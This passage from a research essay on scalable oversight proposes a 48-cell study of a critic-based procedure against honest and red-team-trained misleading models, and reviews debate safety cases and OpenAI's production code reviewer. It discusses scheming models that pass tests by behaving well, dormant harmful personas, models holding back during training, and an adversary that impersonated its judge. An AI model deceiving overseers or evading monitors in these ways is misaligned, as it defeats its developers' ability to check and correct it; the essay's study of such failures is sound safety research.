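The paired design reduces the difference between a model that makes mistakes and one that misleads, because it separately measures how the overseer performs on errors the model knows are errors. It doesn't fully remove this or any of the other six differences between sandwiching and overseeing superhuman AI. The experimenter still has to make the model produce such errors, and a system with its own aims might hide its knowledge in ways that no model organism has been trained to.

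Looking inside the model also partly reduces the need for an answer key. A probe can detect a knowing falsehood by comparing what a model asserts with what it represents internally, so nobody needs to know the truth. A developer could therefore apply a probe to answers that no expert can score. But the developer would be relying on a probe shown to work only on questions people could check, and it could not detect falsehoods that the model itself believed.

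Evidence from activations may help expose errors shared by the overseer and the answer key. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it errs on different questions. But a probe trained on people's labels can reproduce their false beliefs, and it then shares the errors it should expose.

The design doesn't change the size or kind of the capability gap. It also doesn't remove the difference between practised and unfamiliar tasks, and it adds a similar difference between data the probe was trained on and data it wasn't. A model that recognises a test may also represent different things than it would in real use. If a harmful persona stays inactive throughout the experiment, as the Bird Labs goal did with free users, the probe won't detect it, and the experimenter won't be able to tell the model from one without a harmful persona.

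## Combining the designs in one study

Experiments on oversight support conclusions about superhuman systems in two ways. Sandwiching, chains of overseers and chess experiments rely on analogy. If a procedure succeeded across one capability gap, and the gap to a superhuman system is similar, the procedure will probably succeed there too. A direct test, such as the test for local adequacy, uses the system that a developer is about to deploy, so it doesn't depend on one system resembling another.

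*Protocol evaluations*, a forum post built on ideas from Greenblatt and Shlegeris, tries to make the analogy as close as possible. In ordinary sandwiching, non-experts stand in for the experts who will oversee the real system, and it isn't clear how weak they should be for a fair comparison. Suppose a developer wants its most capable model to help with alignment research, where even the best people don't know much. The post avoids the problem by moving the test to a field where much better judges exist.

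1. The developer removes string theory from the model's training data.
2. It trains the model to do string theory, using the process it had planned for alignment research. The overseers know about as much string theory as the best alignment researchers know about alignment.
3. It uses the withheld material to check whether the model's work was any good.

This resembles the number-theory test that Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed, but without a red team that trains the model to give bad advice.

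The method should reveal failures that happen often and that the model isn't trying to hide. Rare failures are harder to detect. If a model would take a catastrophic action in one task out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss it 99% of the time. *Protocol evaluations* suggests filling the test with situations in which the model has the means to cause a catastrophe. If one in 100 ordinary tasks gives the model those means, and it takes the action only in such tasks, a test made up of 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of revealing it.

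A scheming model, which hides its aims until it can act on them, is a worse problem because it can make a weak procedure look good by doing good work in the test. It doesn't need to recognise the test, since it loses nothing by helping with string theory. The post therefore treats these analogies as evidence only about models that aren't scheming, and recommends adding tests in which a red team supplies an adversary.

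### The 48 cells

None of the experiments described so far combines several gap sizes, misleading models, registered task families and evidence from activations. A single study could combine them by testing one procedure throughout, in which a critic model argues that an answer is wrong and the overseer then accepts or rejects the answer. The study would compare this with the same overseer judging without the critic.

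One language model writes all the answers, and three weaker models from a different developer oversee it. The experimenter first measures how well each model does the tasks alone. If the overseen model gets 85% right and the overseers get 75%, 65% and 55%, the gaps are 10, 20 and 30 points. The overseen model has an honest version, which tries to answer correctly, and a misleading version, which a red team has rewarded for wrong answers that the overseer accepts. The experimenter tests each combination of gap and version on eight task families, which gives 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 cells.

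| Use | Task family | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Questions about stories the overseer can't read | Dataset labels |
| Development | Competition mathematics | Known final answers |
| Development | Short programs | Test suites |
| Development | University science questions | Dataset labels |
| Registered | Contract law | Errors marked by experts |
| Registered | Surgery | Errors marked by experts |
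| Registered | Mathematical claims argued in prose | Formal proof of the claim or its negation |
| Registered | Analyses of simulated data | Settings of the program that generated the data |

The study then runs in this order:

1. The team develops the procedure and a probe on the four development families.
2. It freezes both and registers the other four families, its predictions and its analysis.
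3. The red team trains misleading copies of the model against the frozen procedure, one copy for each overseer, on all eight families.
4. In every cell, the overseer judges 200 right and 200 wrong answers, once with the critic and once without. This takes 48 × 400 × 2 = 38,400 judgements.
5. For every wrong answer, the experimenter uses the model's activations to estimate whether it represented the right one, as in the paired design. The honest version supplies 1,600 wrong answers, which all three overseers judge, and the three misleading copies supply 4,800.
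6. People replace the model overseers in eight cells, which cover both versions of the model on the four registered families. They face the misleading copy trained against the overseer whose unaided score is closest to theirs.

The red team trains on the registered families, even though the procedure's developers never used them, because a real misleading system might know a lot about a field its overseers had never practised on. Keeping the adversary away from these families would make the procedure look better than it is. Each overseer needs its own adversary because Arnesen and colleagues found that tricks learned against one judge can fail on another. If a single adversary were trained against the middle overseer, the procedure might look worst at the middle gap only because the adversary was trained there.

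The adversary trains against the overseer and critic together, so its tricks are not tailored to an overseer working alone. This probably makes the critic's measured benefit smaller than its true benefit.

The honest version takes more work to sample because, at 85% accuracy, it has to answer about 1,300 questions per family to produce 200 wrong answers. Experts also have to mark the law and surgery answers by hand.

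### Scores, predictions and failure

The main score is balanced accuracy, which penalises rejected right answers as well as accepted wrong ones. If a critic raises the share of wrong answers caught from 60% to 80%, but also raises the share of right answers rejected from 20% to 40%, balanced accuracy stays at 70%, because the overseer has only become more inclined to reject.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, collected 4,551 judgements from five model overseers on 19 compliance tasks, varying how detailed a record of claimed steps came with the work. More detailed records made overseers more inclined to reject work, contrary to the common worry that such records make them gullible. As a result, some overseers rejected correct work more often. A study that counted only the errors caught would have scored this as an improvement.

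The gain in a cell is the balanced accuracy with the critic minus the balanced accuracy without it. With 400 answers, the gain can vary by about 3 points in either direction by chance. The thresholds in the table are examples of what a team might register.

| Question | Prediction | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The mean gain on registered families is at least half the mean gain on development families | Less than half, or a loss of more than 6 points in any registered family |
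| Wide gaps | The critic adds at least 5 points at the widest gap | Less than 5 points |
| Lies | The overseer catches knowing errors nearly as often as errors of ignorance | A shortfall of more than 10 points |
| People | People gain about as much as the model overseer closest to them in unaided score | A difference of more than 5 points |

Most of the predictions concern averages over many cells, because testing each of the 48 cells separately at the 5% level would make two or three look significant even if the critic did nothing. Success on all four predictions would still be weak evidence about any particular new kind of work, because the prediction interval extends about 36 points on either side of the mean when there are four registered families with a 10-point spread between them.

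### How the parts affect one another

Adding cells reduces the number of people in each. According to a power analysis, the 192 people in the first experiment of *Confirmation bias* gave it an 85% chance of detecting a small effect in its main comparison. Dividing 192 people among all 48 cells would put four in each. If each person judged 20 answers, half of them with the critic, chance would move the measured gain in a cell by about 10 points, which is as large as the effects researchers hope to find. With eight cells of 24 people, chance would move it by about 4 points. Both figures are somewhat low, since some people are better judges than others.

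Model judgements can sometimes make up for a shortage of human ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a model rate every item and people rate a random sample, which researchers then use to correct the model's ratings. The sample size follows from

N / n* = 1 + (N / n − 1) × (1 − R²)

Here n* is the number of human ratings the study would need without a model, n is the number it needs with one, N is the number of model ratings, and R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. If n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.7, the study needs only 65 human ratings.

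Studies of debate overseers probably can't reduce the number of human ratings this much. The accuracy and agreement that Rahman and colleagues measured for GPT-4o and human judges after debates imply an R² of about 0.06. At that value, the formula gives 190 human ratings instead of 200. Kim also shows how to have people rate more items in the categories where the model predicts their ratings badly, but this cuts the human work by only about 13% even in favourable cases.

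The misleading copies help to test the probe because they supply thousands of wrong answers, which the experimenter can limit to questions that the same model answers correctly when nothing rewards it for lying. But a probe tuned on these answers may learn to recognise the effects of the red team's training. It could flag 90% of these lies but only half of the lies told by a model that had learned to mislead in some other way, and the 48 cells would not reveal the difference. The experimenter could check for this by training another model on examples of misleading answers and using its lies only in a final test of the probe. Doing this at one gap size adds eight cells.

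*Protocol evaluations* gives an extreme case of how planted behaviour can distort a test of training methods. A developer who suspects that its training process has produced a scheming model could wipe the weights and run the same process again. This would pass the test perfectly because it would remove everything a red team had planted, but the same process could produce a scheming model again. The 48-cell study avoids this problem because its procedure only judges answers. Testing whether training a model on those judgements would make it honest would require another experiment.

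No family uses a stronger model as its answer key, and the overseers come from a different developer than the models they oversee, to reduce shared errors. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 debate-training experiment, the judge and the model it judged had similar architectures and training data, which they list as a limitation.

Their experiment also shows a difficulty with varying the gap. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, a single critique protected it less well. Letting the solver rebut the critique recovered part of the loss, though rebuttals hadn't helped with the stronger judge. The best procedure may therefore depend on the gap, but a team that tuned the procedure separately at each gap couldn't tell the effect of the gap from the effect of the tuning. The plan uses a single critique at every gap and leaves rebuttals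 for a later study.

### When the results conflict

**Model overseers succeed and people fail.** People may face a wider gap than any of the model overseers, and their unaided scores would show this. If people match a model overseer's unaided score but gain nothing from the procedure, models are poor substitutes for people on these tasks. That wouldn't be surprising, since *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. A developer could still consider the procedure for model overseers, for example as a link in a chain, but shouldn't rely on it with people.

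**People succeed and model overseers fail.** The adversary may have found a trick that works only on models. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, it learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training. A person would probably notice this commentary. Reading a sample of the wrong answers that the model overseers accepted would show whether the adversary had used a similar trick. People's success would still be weak evidence, because the red team trained its copies against models, and an adversary trained against people might do much better.

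**If the procedure works on the honest version and fails on the misleading one**, the importance of the failure depends on how likely the deployed model is to mislead. Suppose the overseer accepts 10% of the honest version's wrong answers and 60% of the misleading version's, and the developer sees a 5% chance that its own model is misleading. The weighted average is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%. *Protocol evaluations* describes a weighted sum like this but suggests that it might be better to consider the three numbers separately. One reason to do so is that a misleading model would choose where to be wrong, so each of its accepted errors could do far more damage than an honest mistake.

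If the overseer catches the misleading version's errors but the probe classifies most of them as ignorance, either the red team's training has damaged the model's knowledge or the probe doesn't work on these lies. To tell which, the experimenter can ask the misleading version the same questions in a setting where it gains nothing by lying. If it answers correctly, the probe is probably at fault. If it doesn't, the model has become incompetent instead of deceptive, and those cells provide no evidence about lies.

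### Use in a safety case

Developers could use such results in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what one would look like for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Their argument has four main claims:

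1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because debate training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues place the agent in an offline datacentre. It works on a question for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the datacentre. The argument depends on how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes about ten errors. If sabotage needs 50 bad actions, the developer is probably safe, but if it needs five, the argument fails. They assume that the agent would use every error in the most harmful way available.

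Researchers can test several of their assumptions by experiment. One is that human judges do not make large systematic errors, which researchers could test with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where they can check the answers. Buhl and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to questions without checkable answers, and that nobody knows what level of error is low enough. Another assumption is that a model that simulates the human judges during training copies them faithfully. The cells with people would provide evidence on the first assumption, and comparing people with model overseers would provide evidence on how well a model can stand in for a person.

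Researchers also need to find out whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice. These are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate avoids them, but most experiments so far have used simple debates about the QuALITY stories.

The 48-cell study couldn't provide exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. If a model held back during the red team's training, every misleading cell would look better than it should. The study is also too small to establish a very low error rate. Even if an overseer rejected all 200 wrong answers in a cell, the experimenter could conclude only that the overseer accepts fewer than about 1.5% of wrong answers.

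Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have tended to present one after development, as a justification. A developer who took this criticism seriously would repeat the oversight experiments as the system changed.

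### Oversight procedures in production

At OpenAI, a model automatically reviews every proposed code change within the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. When it leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz presented the system as scalable oversight in practice. These OpenAI sources complicate the statement in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that no frontier lab is documented as using scalable oversight protocols in production.

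Whether this is a counterexample depends on what counts as a protocol. In the broad sense, a programmer who decides on a code change after reading a model's criticism is following an oversight protocol, which resembles a debate in which no other model answers the critic. But the reviewer is the same underlying model that writes OpenAI's automated code, so the arrangement lacks the weaker overseer used in the experiments. If "protocol" means only debate, consultancy, weak-to-strong training or nested oversight, the claim is consistent with the laboratories' published work described so far. Google DeepMind's debate training and Anthropic's trial of a weak-to-strong method were both research experiments.

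OpenAI has since come to rely less on human judgement in one product. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate model that approves or denies a coding agent's riskier actions in the user's place. They caution that it doesn't protect against scheming.

Production data from OpenAI's code reviewer are a poor substitute for an experiment with an answer key. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms, even though it then catches fewer bugs, because people bypass a noisy tool. Programmers acted on 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding model, compared with 53% on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues monitor this difference for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, and so far consider the reviewer about equally effective on both kinds of change.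 Neither percentage accounts for bugs that both the reviewer and the programmers missed.
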